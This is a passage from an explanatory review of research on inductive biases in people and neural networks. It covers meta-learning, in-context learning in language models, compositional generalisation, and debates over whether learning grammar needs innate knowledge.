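People's descriptions can carry their biases too. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* with a game on a four-by-four grid of covered tiles. Some tiles are red and the rest white, and the player has to uncover all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. A player who knows what patterns to expect does better.

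To find out which patterns people expect, the researchers showed someone a grid with one tile hidden and asked which colour would fit "a very simple rule". They passed the completed grid to another person with a different tile hidden, and so on, and kept the 500 grids that came up most often. For comparison, they trained a network to guess hidden tiles in these grids, then used it to generate new grids in the same way. No person chose the network's grids, but their statistics were similar to those of the human grids, including the number of red tiles.

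People did better on the human grids, but a network trained to play on those grids did better on the machine-made ones, which it had never trained on. The network had learned something useful about the grids, but not the patterns people see in them.

Kumar and colleagues then had the network also predict, as it played, a list of numbers representing a text description of the whole grid. They had collected nine to 12 descriptions of each grid from people. As a control, they generated literal descriptions that gave the row and column of every red tile. They also tried short computer programs that draw the grid by moving a pen. In one version, the system that wrote the programs could save a useful piece, such as the instructions for a U shape, and reuse it as a single instruction.

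| What the network also had to predict | Where it then played better |
|---|---|
| People's descriptions | human grids |
| Literal lists of red tiles | machine-made grids |
| The grid itself | no clear difference |
| Programs with reusable pieces | human grids |
| Programs without reusable pieces | no clear difference |

People's descriptions made the network better at human grids but worse at machine-made ones. So the network had acquired a bias, with the usual drawback of doing worse where the bias doesn't fit, and had not just become better at the game.

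Kumar and colleagues think the reason is abstraction. A person can describe seven tiles as a U, and a program that has saved the U as a reusable piece can draw it with one instruction. Grids with short human descriptions also tended to have short programs, but only if the programs could reuse pieces. A literal list of the tiles contains all the information needed to rebuild the grid, but a network can predict that list without representing the tiles as a U, whereas to predict "U shape" it has to represent the pattern as people do.

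The language model that turned the descriptions into numbers may have contributed to the bias, because it had already learned from a great deal of human writing. It can't be the whole explanation, because the literal lists went through the same model without producing a human-like bias. The method lets people pass on a bias that nobody has identified, but they have to write thousands of descriptions even for a very small grid, and Kumar and colleagues expect this to become impractical in larger settings.

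### Practising on new words

Ordinary text can also supply the practice problems. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called Minnow. Each episode takes five sentences that contain the same uncommon word, such as "ski", and replaces the word with a placeholder. The network learns to predict each sentence from those before it. To predict the fifth sentence well, it has to infer from the first four what sort of word is missing. The same placeholder stands for different words in different episodes, so, as in MLC, the weights can't store its meaning. Training alternates these episodes with ordinary next-word prediction, which teaches the rest of the language.

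Wang and colleagues trained networks from random weights on two collections of text. The first contained 5.8 million words and punctuation marks of speech to children, with 7,790 of the words used as practice words. The second contained 7.8 million words and punctuation marks, and also included children's books, conversations and encyclopedia articles. They estimate that a child hears between 3 million and 12 million words a year.

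In the test, the network was given four new words, each with four example sentences, and had to decide which word belonged in another sentence. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The networks scored 72 per cent after training on speech to children and 77 per cent after training on the mixed text. Llama-3 8B, a 2024 language model from Meta trained on vastly more text, scored 71 and 78 per cent on the same two tests.

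The comparison slightly favours the small networks. The test had the same format as their practice, whereas Llama saw an invented word such as "dax" in a list of sentences, and Wang and colleagues note that its spelling could mislead Llama. Still, on this skill, practice made up for the small networks having seen far less text. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama some practice with Minnow, it also got better at telling new words apart and at using and defining them.

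Ordinary training may not produce this kind of improvement. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children need fewer examples to learn a word as they get older, whereas language models trained in the ordinary way on speech to children did not speed up. Frank mentions meta-learning as one way models might come to learn words quickly.

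With Minnow, the designer has to decide only that uncommon words are worth practising on, but has less control over which biases the network acquires. The network never sees an object, so the test can't show whether it would extend "dax" to objects of the same shape, and choosing the right sentence doesn't require mutual exclusivity.

### Who chooses the practice problems?

An obvious objection to all of this is that researchers get out the bias they put in. A network that practises on concepts with short formulas will prefer short formulas, which is a demonstration that practice works and tells us little about why people have the preference. The objection is stronger for some methods than for others:

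| Method | What the researchers supply |
|---|---|
| Distilling a prior | a Bayesian model that already contains the bias |
| Copying a model, then training on answers | an approximate Bayesian model and people's answers |
| Predicting descriptions | tasks and descriptions that come from people |
| Practising on new words | ordinary text, divided into episodes |

In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) reduced the researchers' role by taking their tasks from a broad visual vocabulary. They started with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide CLIP's internal activity into thousands of units, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of thing, such as fabric items, small animals or kitchen objects. The task for each unit was to judge whether a picture would activate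 it. A transformer saw a series of pictures, with the right answer after each one, so it had to work out the concept from a few examples.

The transformer received each picture as a list of numbers from one of four existing image networks. Meta-learning could change these lists only through a single linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the numbers. Demircan and colleagues, who had not used any human answers in training, then tested whether this transformation brought the lists closer to how people see the pictures.

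One test used over 4.6 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. The transformed lists predicted these choices better than the originals did for all four image networks. They also better predicted how people learned a hidden category, such as kitchen objects, from feedback. In a task where people learned which pictures earned rewards, the transformed lists improved predictions for two of the four networks and made no clear difference for the other two.

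Exposure to useful concepts was only part of the reason for the improvement. Demircan and colleagues trained another model on the same tasks but gave it a fixed output for each one, so it never had to work out a new task from examples, and it usually matched people less well. The content of the tasks mattered too. When the tasks came from an earlier layer of CLIP, whose units respond to textures and parts of objects, the match with people's behaviour was weaker in nearly every test.

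This partly answers the objection, because nobody chose each concept to reproduce a known human bias. But CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its concepts reflect how people divide up the world, and the researchers chose which layer to take them from. The tests also measured which pictures people find similar and how they learn categories, so they don't show whether the network would extend a new name by shape.

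Children don't get their practice problems from CLIP or a Bayesian model. In 2024, Irie and Lake knew of no successful meta-learning model whose training episodes imitated a child's environment. Minnow comes closer because its sentences include some that parents actually said, but it presents five uses of a word together, while a child may hear them weeks apart.

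## Do large language models pick up these biases from ordinary text?

Much of a language model's ordinary training text works like a series of small learning problems, even though nobody has divided it into episodes. A novel introduces an invented name and keeps using it, a contract defines "the Tenant", and a list pairs countries with their capitals. To predict the next word well, a model has to pick up the name, definition or pattern from the passage itself, because its weights can't already contain a name that a novelist has just made up. Next-word prediction therefore rewards learning from context, which makes it an unplanned form of meta-learning. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes it in these terms and adds that the new tasks can't be totally unrelated to those met in training.

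*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) tested this idea by disrupting parallel structures, which are phrases in the same passage that follow the same template, in the training text. Models trained on the altered text were 51.1 per cent less accurate on in-context tasks than models trained on the original. Disrupting random words instead reduced accuracy by only 1.5 per cent.

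### What makes a network learn from context

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the properties of text that lead transformers to learn from examples in their input. They used Omniglot characters instead of words so that they could vary one property at a time. A transformer saw eight labelled characters and then had to label another. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels in its weights or look for a match among the eight examples. To find out which it did, they showed it several drawings of two new characters, arbitrarily labelled 0 and 1, and had it label one more drawing. Because the labels were arbitrary, the network could beat 50 per cent only by using the examples.

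Networks learned to use the examples when characters came in bursts, the way an unusual word might appear three times on one page and then not again for months. They also needed many different characters, each of them rare. Giving a character several possible labels helped too, because it made memorizing labels less useful. Recurrent networks trained on the same data never did better than chance, so the architecture also mattered.

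Whatever strengthened learning from context usually weakened memory. A network managed both when the characters' frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the frequency of an item depends on its rank x:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}$$

If α is 1, the second most common item turns up half as often as the first, and the third most common one-third as often. Words in natural languages roughly follow this pattern. The network memorised the ten or so most common characters and relied on the examples for the rest.

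### Why the ability can fade

In-context learning can disappear with further training, even as the network gets better at its training task. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, followed this in a small transformer trained on similar sequences. At first the network copied the label of the matching character. Later it relied on its memory of each character's label and used the examples only to narrow the choice to the labels shown in them. Both strategies used the network's second layer in almost the same way, so the slower, memory-based strategy helped the copying strategy emerge before replacing it. In-context learning lasted when the examples included the same drawing as the query, not just another drawing of the same character.

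Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer a more general explanation. In their problems, a task is a hidden list of numbers β. The answer to an input x is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in β, plus some noise. The learner sees a few inputs with their answers and predicts the next answer. If training uses a fixed set of tasks, the solution with the lowest training error is

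$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(\beta_t \cdot x)}{\sum_t w_t} \qquad w_t = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\sum_i (y_i - \beta_t \cdot x_i)^2\Big)$$

Here β_t is the t-th training task, β_t · x is the answer that task would give, and ε is the size of the noise. The weight w_t is large when task t fits the examples well. The formula is Bayes' rule with a prior that gives every training task the same probability and all other tasks none. A learner with that prior treats a new task as a blend of old ones, so a perfectly trained model could not learn a really new task from context.

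Turnbull and Simon argue that learners generalise to new tasks because they have not yet memorised the training tasks. They derived this for kernel machines, a simpler type of learner with features fixed in advance. Such a learner learns the simple parts of the formula first, and those parts nearly match the solution for a prior spread over all possible tasks. With 16 training tasks, the error on new tasks fell close to the best possible, then rose again as the learner memorised. Transformers also memorised much later when the researchers made the training tasks follow a bell curve more closely, without adding any tasks. Text contains far more than 16 kinds of task, which may help language models keep generalising, though the derivation covers a setting very different from language.

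Real training runs are less orderly. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved copies of open models from different points in training. One test shows three sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of the correct 8. OLMo3-32B was right 81 per cent of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), never after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent of the time after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ten standard data sets stayed steady, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the swings. Larger models did better, but their accuracy swung in the same way on harder problems. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow solutions compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the most recent training text determines which one the model uses.

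### Two ways of learning in one network

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, argue that these two kinds of learning in neural networks resemble two ways people learn. An expert violinist who picks up a mandolin may quickly work out how its strings are tuned, though learning the violin took thousands of hours. People tend to learn simple rules quickly, and they learn them better when related examples are grouped in blocks. When there is no simple rule, they learn gradually and do better when the examples are mixed. In one category-learning experiment, blocking gave an advantage of 0.47 standard deviations when a single feature decided the category, and mixing gave an advantage of 0.33 when two features decided it jointly.

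Russin and colleagues based their main test on an earlier experiment with people, in which 25 coloured animals each had a place on a five-by-five grid, with colour determining one coordinate and the type of animal the other. Participants studied nine of the animals and then had to place the other 16. Someone who knows where blue things and alligators go can place a blue alligator without having seen one. When the examples came in blocks, 47 of 58 people (81 per cent) generalised this way, compared with 36 of 60 (60 per cent) when the examples were mixed.

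A transformer that had practised on many such tasks showed the same pattern. With its weights frozen, it placed unseen animals correctly and did better when the examples came in blocks. The researchers then rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates. The network could no longer solve the task from context, but it could still learn the study examples by adjusting its weights. This way it did better with mixed examples, because later blocks overwrote what it had learned from earlier ones. A network that had not practised learned the study examples but failed on new combinations, whatever the order.

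A network that solves a task from context makes few errors, so training barely changes its weights, and it retains little once the examples are gone. When Russin and colleagues blocked some of the network's access to earlier examples, it learned more slowly but retained more afterwards. People also learn simple responses more slowly, and retain them better, when they have more to keep in mind.

The comparison is between patterns of results, and the network preferred blocks because the researchers had arranged its practice tasks in blocks. But they also gave the grid task to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, language models not trained on it. Both generalised well to new combinations, did better with blocks and did poorly on the rotated grid. These models are several generations old, but their results show that ordinary text can produce a human-like preference for simple rules and orderly examples. Russin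 and colleagues speculate that this happens because writers keep related things together.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained people and transformers on the same task, testing 530 people in all. Participants saw a ring of seven images and seven numbers, with another image in the middle, and had to choose a number. The correct number was always three places clockwise from the ring image that matched the middle one. Nobody told them this rule, and they could instead memorise the pairs, because each image kept the same number throughout training. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

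| Training | Learner | New images, where only the rule works | Old images, where only memory works |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images equally common (α = 0) | People | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| | Transformers | about 100% | about 10% |
| A few images very common (α = 4) | People | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| | Transformers | about 10% | about 100% |

Varied examples led both transformers and people to find the rule, and repeated examples led them to memorise. At α = 1, where Chan and colleagues had found both abilities together, individual transformers mostly ended up with one or the other. An equal mix of varied and repeated examples worked better, with 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people doing well on both tests.

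### New words and new rules in recent models

A model can often answer a question about new words correctly by copying a similar example. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying gives the wrong answer. In one prompt, the ending "-il" means small, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt then shows three of the four combinations, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for the word for many big wugs. Following the rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change in every prompt.

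Of 17 open models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight favoured the correct one, and three were in between. Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. Somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens, its choice came to depend more on the word "many" in the question than on the closest example. It began to pick the right answer from four options more often than chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and could write the answer unaided only at about 3.6 trillion. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar order in the same model, which could already copy a repeated label at 42 billion tokens but could not find a label by the kind of thing it belonged to until 630 billion.

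Practice made this much faster. Yang and colleagues continued training another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on text in which 3 per cent was invented documents that defined word endings and then used them. The model learned to write the correct forms almost every time. Natural passages that only contained definitions did not have this effect. Five larger models also trained on the invented documents did not improve overall on other tests of combining instructions, and two got worse on a version of SCAN. Exercises in following new definitions, made from real documents, improved accuracy with made-up category labels by up to 17.6 percentage points but did not help with the word endings. The ways a model learns to use a prompt therefore depend fairly closely on the text it trains on.

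The strongest systems now infer rules very well from a few examples. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the source of the coloured-grid puzzles that Do and colleagues studied, has grown into a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the December results of a contest on the second version, where the winning program solved 91.25 per cent of the private puzzles, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier. People who tried this version when it came out averaged about 60 per cent. The contest programs are specialised and adapt to each puzzle as they solve it, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model learns from text.

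ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games with no stated rules or goals. It scores a system partly by how many actions it needs compared with people, so 100 per cent means finishing the games about as efficiently as the human players did. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 per cent with such an adapter. The best systems therefore match people on these games, though the result depends heavily on the software around the model. Developers train these models in many ways besides predicting text, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the ability came from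 text alone.

### Does scale produce composition?

Larger models tend to do better, but size alone does not explain which models succeed. In the word-ending test, Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, followed the rule. In 2025 Redhardt and two colleagues reported that making networks and their training sets larger can lead to compositional generalisation, provided that the training data cover the parts and their combinations widely enough. In a November 2026 study, Pruthi and colleagues examined that condition, which they call module coverage. A module is one of the simple functions, such as sorting letters, that their networks had to apply in sequence. Coverage is good if each function appears in training in the same positions, and next to the same functions, as in the test.

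Poor training coverage hurt even the networks that wrote out every intermediate step. Their accuracy fell steadily as the functions' test positions moved further from their training positions, and fell sharply on sequences much longer or shorter than those in training. MLC failed similarly on SCAN's longer commands.

Networks trained only on final answers had the more basic problem of relying on equivalent sequences, which Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. When the researchers used functions that replace each letter according to a random table, so that no two sequences are equivalent, these networks got every new sequence wrong, even with only two functions. With the ordinary functions, accuracy rose from near zero to about 80 per cent as the share of test sequences with an equivalent in training went from none to all.

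A careless definition of "new" can hide this. Pruthi and colleagues treated two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1 per cent of inputs. When they removed all equivalents of the test sequences from the training set, accuracy was 4 per cent. When they instead required agreement on at least 95 per cent of inputs, accuracy was 84 per cent, because many partial equivalents stayed in the training set. A benchmark designer using the 95 per cent threshold would have concluded that these networks could combine functions in new ways.

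A larger, 12-layer network showed similar trends, as did Llama 3 8B, a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. The researchers trained it further to predict the output of short computer programs. It improved substantially on a program if it had seen another that did the same job, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the programs' names with random strings made no difference. Real programs vary in many ways at once, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence between programs explains the whole gain.

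### Coverage or bias?

These results make it hard to tell whether a language model that matches people on a new problem shares their biases. A person who learns an invented language from 14 examples must have strong biases, but a model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that text may include so many glossaries, codes and puzzles that the model needs only weak ones. In Griffiths' curve-fitting demonstration, the eighth-degree curves became accurate once they were fitted to 100 points, even though they still lacked the quadratic learner's bias.

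One way to separate the two is to give a model examples that contradict what it has memorised. Wen and colleagues labelled favourable film reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", then asked models to label another review. Small models consistently kept to the labels' usual meanings on one set of film reviews, while large models often followed the examples. Yang's word endings serve a similar purpose, since a model can't have memorised an ending that changes with every prompt.

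The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a related test in the 1980s, which *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compares to current tests of neural networks. A language with ten names and ten predicates has 100 simple sentences, and a speaker could in principle have learned the meaning of each one separately. Quine doubted that behaviour could reveal whether a speaker had done so. Evans suggested introducing an eleventh name in one new sentence. If the speaker at once understands the name with the other nine predicates, separate memories can't explain it. For a language model, the new name must not appear in the training text, and by Pruthi and colleagues' standard the combinations should also do something new.

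A model that passes such tests can combine parts, but may still have different preferences from people. An inductive bias shows most clearly when several answers fit the evidence equally well, as in the "zup" problem that Lake and colleagues gave to adults. Researchers can give models such questions, with new words each time, and compare the whole spread of answers with people's. In the number game, o1-mini resembled people when it had four examples but not when it had one, which leaves more answers possible.

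Giving people and networks identical training removes the difference in coverage for the task itself. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield did this in an experiment on the order of training, with 50 people in each group. People who saw varied images first and repeated ones later applied the rule to new images better than people who saw the opposite order, and both groups remembered the old images equally well. Transformers lost whichever strategy they had learned first. The learners still did not start out equal, because the people brought a lifetime of other learning to the task and the transformers started from scratch.

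## Does learning grammar require innate knowledge of language?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children come to know more about the grammar of their language than they could work out from what they hear, so they must be born with some knowledge of language, which linguists call universal grammar. He called this argument the poverty of the stimulus, where the "stimulus" is the speech that children hear. Quine's "gavagai" problem also starts from evidence that fits several hypotheses, but any suitable bias would solve it. Chomsky drew the stronger conclusion that children need a bias that is both innate and specific to language.

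### Two rules for asking a question

English speakers turn "The boy can swim" into a question by moving "can" to the front. A child who hears many pairs like this could explain them with either of two rules:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. (Auxiliaries are helping verbs such as "can", "is" and "will".)
- The structural rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

The rules give different results only when the subject contains an auxiliary, as in "The boy who can swim is hungry". The linear rule produces "Can the boy who swim is hungry?" and the structural rule produces "Is the boy who can swim hungry?" To follow the structural rule, a speaker has to treat "the boy who can swim" as one unit.

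Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, set out the argument as a series of steps. Applied to questions, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A child has to find the right rule among several possible ones.
2. What the child hears is limited and fits some of the wrong rules too, and adults rarely point out which sentences are impossible.
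3. Children settle on the right rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do this from what children hear.
5. So children must have biases specific to language that lead them to the right rule.

The first three steps establish only that children need an inductive bias. The claim that this bias must be about language depends on step 4, which relies on nobody having found a general-purpose learner that can learn the correct rule. An opponent can challenge the argument by showing that children hear enough to choose between the rules, or by building such a learner.

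The best-known evidence for step 3 comes from Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, who in 1987 had children put questions to a Jabba the Hutt doll. An experimenter would say, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." In figures that Yang and colleagues collected, children younger than four years and seven months got such questions right 38 per cent of the time, and children between that age and six got 80 per cent right. No child said "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", the mistake the linear rule predicts. A common mistake was an extra "is", as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" We can't tell from that sentence which "is" the child copied to the front, so it is weak evidence for either rule.

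### How rare are the deciding sentences?

A child who heard "Is the boy who can swim hungry?" would have direct evidence against the linear rule. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz questioned whether such sentences are as rare as linguists had assumed. Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied that they make up less than 0.1 per cent of the sentences adults say to children. The 2026 assessment found 0.22 per cent in a broader collection that also includes film subtitles and simple written texts. Ten million words, which is towards the low end of estimates for what a five-year-old has heard, is about a million sentences at ten words each. A child who had heard that many would have met fewer than 1,000 such sentences by the first estimate and about 2,200 by the second.

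Whether 1,000 sentences are enough depends on how children learn from them, so the count alone can't settle the dispute. Children also hear slips of the tongue and unfinished sentences, so a cautious learner might dismiss a rare pattern as noise. But suppose a Bayesian learner thought each sentence that distinguishes the rules was 100 times as likely under the structural rule as under the linear one. Each such sentence would multiply the odds in favor of the structural rule by 100, and a handful would overcome a strong prior for the linear rule. Children also hear much indirect evidence that phrases work as units. For example, "the boy who can swim" can follow a verb or a preposition as well as serve as a subject.

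### A learner that compares whole grammars

Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier built such a model in *The Learnability of Abstract Syntactic Principles* (2011). They took what adults said to one American child, Adam, and replaced each word with its grammatical category, such as noun or auxiliary. They then compared grammars that listed the sentences, grammars that built them from left to right, and grammars that built them out of phrases that can contain other phrases. Each grammar's score came from Bayes' rule, with a higher prior for shorter grammars and, by the size principle, a higher likelihood for grammars that allow little beyond the sentences Adam heard. The score therefore penalizes both a list of every sentence, which fits perfectly but is very long, and a grammar that allows any word order, which is short but fits badly.

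Phrases offer a good compromise because a grammar can reuse them. Suppose a noun phrase can take six forms and appear in three places: before the verb, after it and after a preposition. A grammar with phrases describes the six forms once and refers to them three times. A grammar that only works from left to right has to describe them separately for each place, which makes 18 descriptions. The simpler grammars scored better when they had to explain only the most common types of sentence, but the phrase-based grammar scored best when all types were included. It could also handle questions like "Is the boy who can swim hungry?", although Adam's parents had not asked any such questions in the recordings.

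The model's learner can represent both kinds of grammar from the start, prefers short ones, and already knows which words are nouns and which are auxiliaries. The model also compares grammars that the researchers had largely prepared, so it doesn't explain how a child would come up with them. But the learner has no built-in preference for phrases, which Chomsky's followers took to be innate. The ability to put units inside larger units need not be specific to language, since people also do this when they plan a day or cook a meal.

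Perfors and colleagues showed that a general-purpose learner can discover that sentences consist of phrases, which weakens step 4. They did not show that the learner would use this structure in its rule for questions. A child could know that sentences consist of phrases and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary.

### Networks that learned the wrong rule

Ordinary neural networks have neither rule built in, so researchers can train one on ambiguous sentences and see which rule it learns. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The network receives a statement followed by a marker that means either "copy this" or "turn this into a question". Every question in training fits both rules, while the 10,000 test examples fit only the structural one.

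In 2018 Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen found that recurrent networks trained this way tended to move the first auxiliary. They later found that networks did better if their calculations followed the sentence's phrase structure, but those networks had been given the structure that children supposedly need to discover.

These sentences came from a small artificial grammar, so the training data might have caused the failure. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore, with the same three researchers, trained recurrent networks and transformers on transcripts of real speech to children. Both kinds of network learned to predict the next word well, but the questions they formed fitted the linear rule better than the structural one. This result supports step 4 for two popular kinds of network, at roughly the scale of a child's experience.

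### What makes structure emerge

Researchers have since found several ways to make networks more likely to learn structural rules without building structure into them. One is to train them for longer. Shikhar Murty and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers can switch to the structural rule if training continues long after they have stopped improving on familiar kinds of sentence. Anyone who stopped training at the usual point would have concluded that the network was biased towards rules based on word order.

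The training objective also affects whether networks generalise structurally. In the older experiments, the loss measured only errors in the question the network produced. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same sentences but trained transformers to predict every word, as language models do, and these networks generalised structurally. Their explanation, which resembles that of Perfors and colleagues, is that a network that has to predict whole sentences benefits from finding the most compact description of them, and a description built on phrases is more compact.

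Information about meaning can also help. Yedetore and Najoung Kim reported gains in 2024 from training networks on what sentences mean as well as on the words. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues add that images and training sentences with deeper nesting can help too. Children get meaning and images with most of what they hear, so these experiments bring the networks closer to a child's situation. But according to the 2026 assessment, most of the successes come from artificial sentences, which are far tidier than real speech.

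Yang and colleagues therefore tested transformers on more natural text. They mixed transcribed speech with children's stories and other simple writing, and removed every sentence they had identified as direct evidence for the structural rule. They asked whether a network gave "Will the man who did read the book leave?" a higher probability than a version with the wrong auxiliary at the front. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

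| Learner and training text | 10 million words | 30 million words | 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, child-like text without deciding sentences | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% |
| Transformer, child-like text with deciding sentences | 55.0% | 53.3% | 54.1% |
| Transformer, Wikipedia | 61.0% | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| Model that looks at the previous four words, child-like text without deciding sentences | 60.7% | 56.8% | 56.9% |

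Yang and colleagues treat the transformers' scores, which are reliably above chance, as evidence that networks can learn this kind of rule without direct evidence. For questions, the scores don't show that the transformers learned the structural rule, because a model that looks at only four words did at least as well, and it can't follow the structure of a long sentence. The paper's text also says that child-like training worked better than Wikipedia for questions, but its accuracy figures show the opposite.

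Putting the deciding sentences back made almost no difference, so their rarity can't be the main obstacle for these networks. More text didn't help either, and the score was 51.9 per cent after 100 million child-like words. But GPT-2, an older language model with the same basic design and 40 gigabytes of training text, scored 78.7 per cent, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored over 90 per cent on every part of the test. Networks can learn the preference from text, but the ones that did had much more of it than children need.

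The assessment also covered three other cases that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar, and the transformers did better on all of them. One is the rule that "herself" in "The boy said the girl likes herself" must refer to the girl. Transformers scored 65 per cent on such sentences after 50 million words and 73 per cent after 100 million. Children score 57.5 per cent at age four and 89.4 per cent at six. These numbers are only roughly comparable, because the children acted out or produced sentences while the networks compared probabilities.

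Yang and colleagues then tried adding biases. They trained one network on nested brackets before any English, made another weight words by their distance in the sentence's grammatical tree, and gave a third a bias toward recent words that faded during training. The network with the trees did best on general tests of grammar, followed by the one with the fading bias. On the four disputed cases the gains were small and inconsistent, although the trees helped with questions. McCoy and Griffiths' distilled prior also had uneven effects on English grammar.

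A learned preference for structure may also be much narrower than an innate one. Universal grammar is supposed to apply to any language a child hears. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a network's preference would carry over from one language to another, using agreement between subject and verb. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", a linear rule would make the verb agree with "donkey", the nearest noun. The networks trained first on a language with many sentences like this, then on English text without them. Compared with networks that had never seen such sentences, they scored 5.5 percentage points higher on English if the first language had also been English, 1.7 if it had been German, 1.0 if Russian and 0.5 if Japanese. When the researchers gave the two stages separate vocabularies, the first stage didn't help even when both languages were English. The networks seem to have tied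 much of the preference to particular words. Yamaguchi and colleagues make no claim about children.

### Impossible languages

A learner's biases also show in what it finds hard to learn. If people are born with universal grammar, there should be languages that children could not learn normally, such as one in which speakers mark a verb by adding a syllable exactly four words later. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". As evidence, they cited a 2020 paper in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that recurrent networks could learn subject-verb agreement in partly reversed sentences. If the claim about ChatGPT is true, networks lack the human bias, and their success with English is weak evidence about how people learn it.

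Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim more broadly in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered a collection of English text and trained a small GPT-2 on each version five times. Some versions shuffled the words at random, in a fixed order for each sentence length, or within stretches of three to ten word pieces. Others reversed all or part of each sentence. In a third group, a marker for singular or plural came four words or word pieces after the verb instead of directly after it.

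Ordinary English was easier than every altered version, as measured by perplexity. Random shuffling was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles, and shuffles within shorter stretches were easier. Reversal did much less harm. Results for the counting rules were so close to those for the English-like version that the researchers ran finer tests. In these, the network predicted the marker best when the marker came directly after the verb, but it also learned to count. Inside the network, all three versions led to the same sort of solution, which the network reached sooner with the English-like version.

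Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that this misses Chomsky's point. A random shuffle leaves no word order to learn, and a different shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many arbitrary languages, so any learner would struggle with either. The informative cases are simple languages that people supposedly can't learn, and the network learned several of these almost as easily as English. Tim Hunter raised a related objection in 2025, that Kallini and colleagues never compared a counting rule with one based on phrases. "Put the marker right after the verb" is itself a rule about position, so the results may show only that the network prefers short distances to long ones.

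Later studies extended the test to other languages and reached different conclusions. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on matching texts in 12 languages. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower perplexity than all its altered versions at every stage of training. The exception was Italian, where a version with neighbouring words swapped in pairs had about the same perplexity as the real language. Perplexity did not reliably separate real from altered languages when compared across languages, since real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for the network than English shuffled in groups of three.

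Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no reliable preference for real languages even when they compared each language with altered versions of itself. Across nine languages with six altered versions each, the network learned the real language more easily in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In eight of the nine languages, it learned real sentences more easily than ones with neighbouring words swapped, but in seven it learned fully reversed sentences at least as easily as the originals.

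Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of alterations. One of Ziv's swaps only the first and third words of a sentence, which adds little difficulty for a network. Counting how many comparisons go each way also gives a negligible difference the same weight as a large one. The two studies also split text into words differently and used different training settings. Ziv and colleagues reply that a measure of human-like bias should not depend on such details. They have a point, because children learn language under very different conditions and still end up with the same kinds of grammar. On the present evidence, small transformers have a bias against scrambled word order and at most a weak bias against simple unnatural rules.

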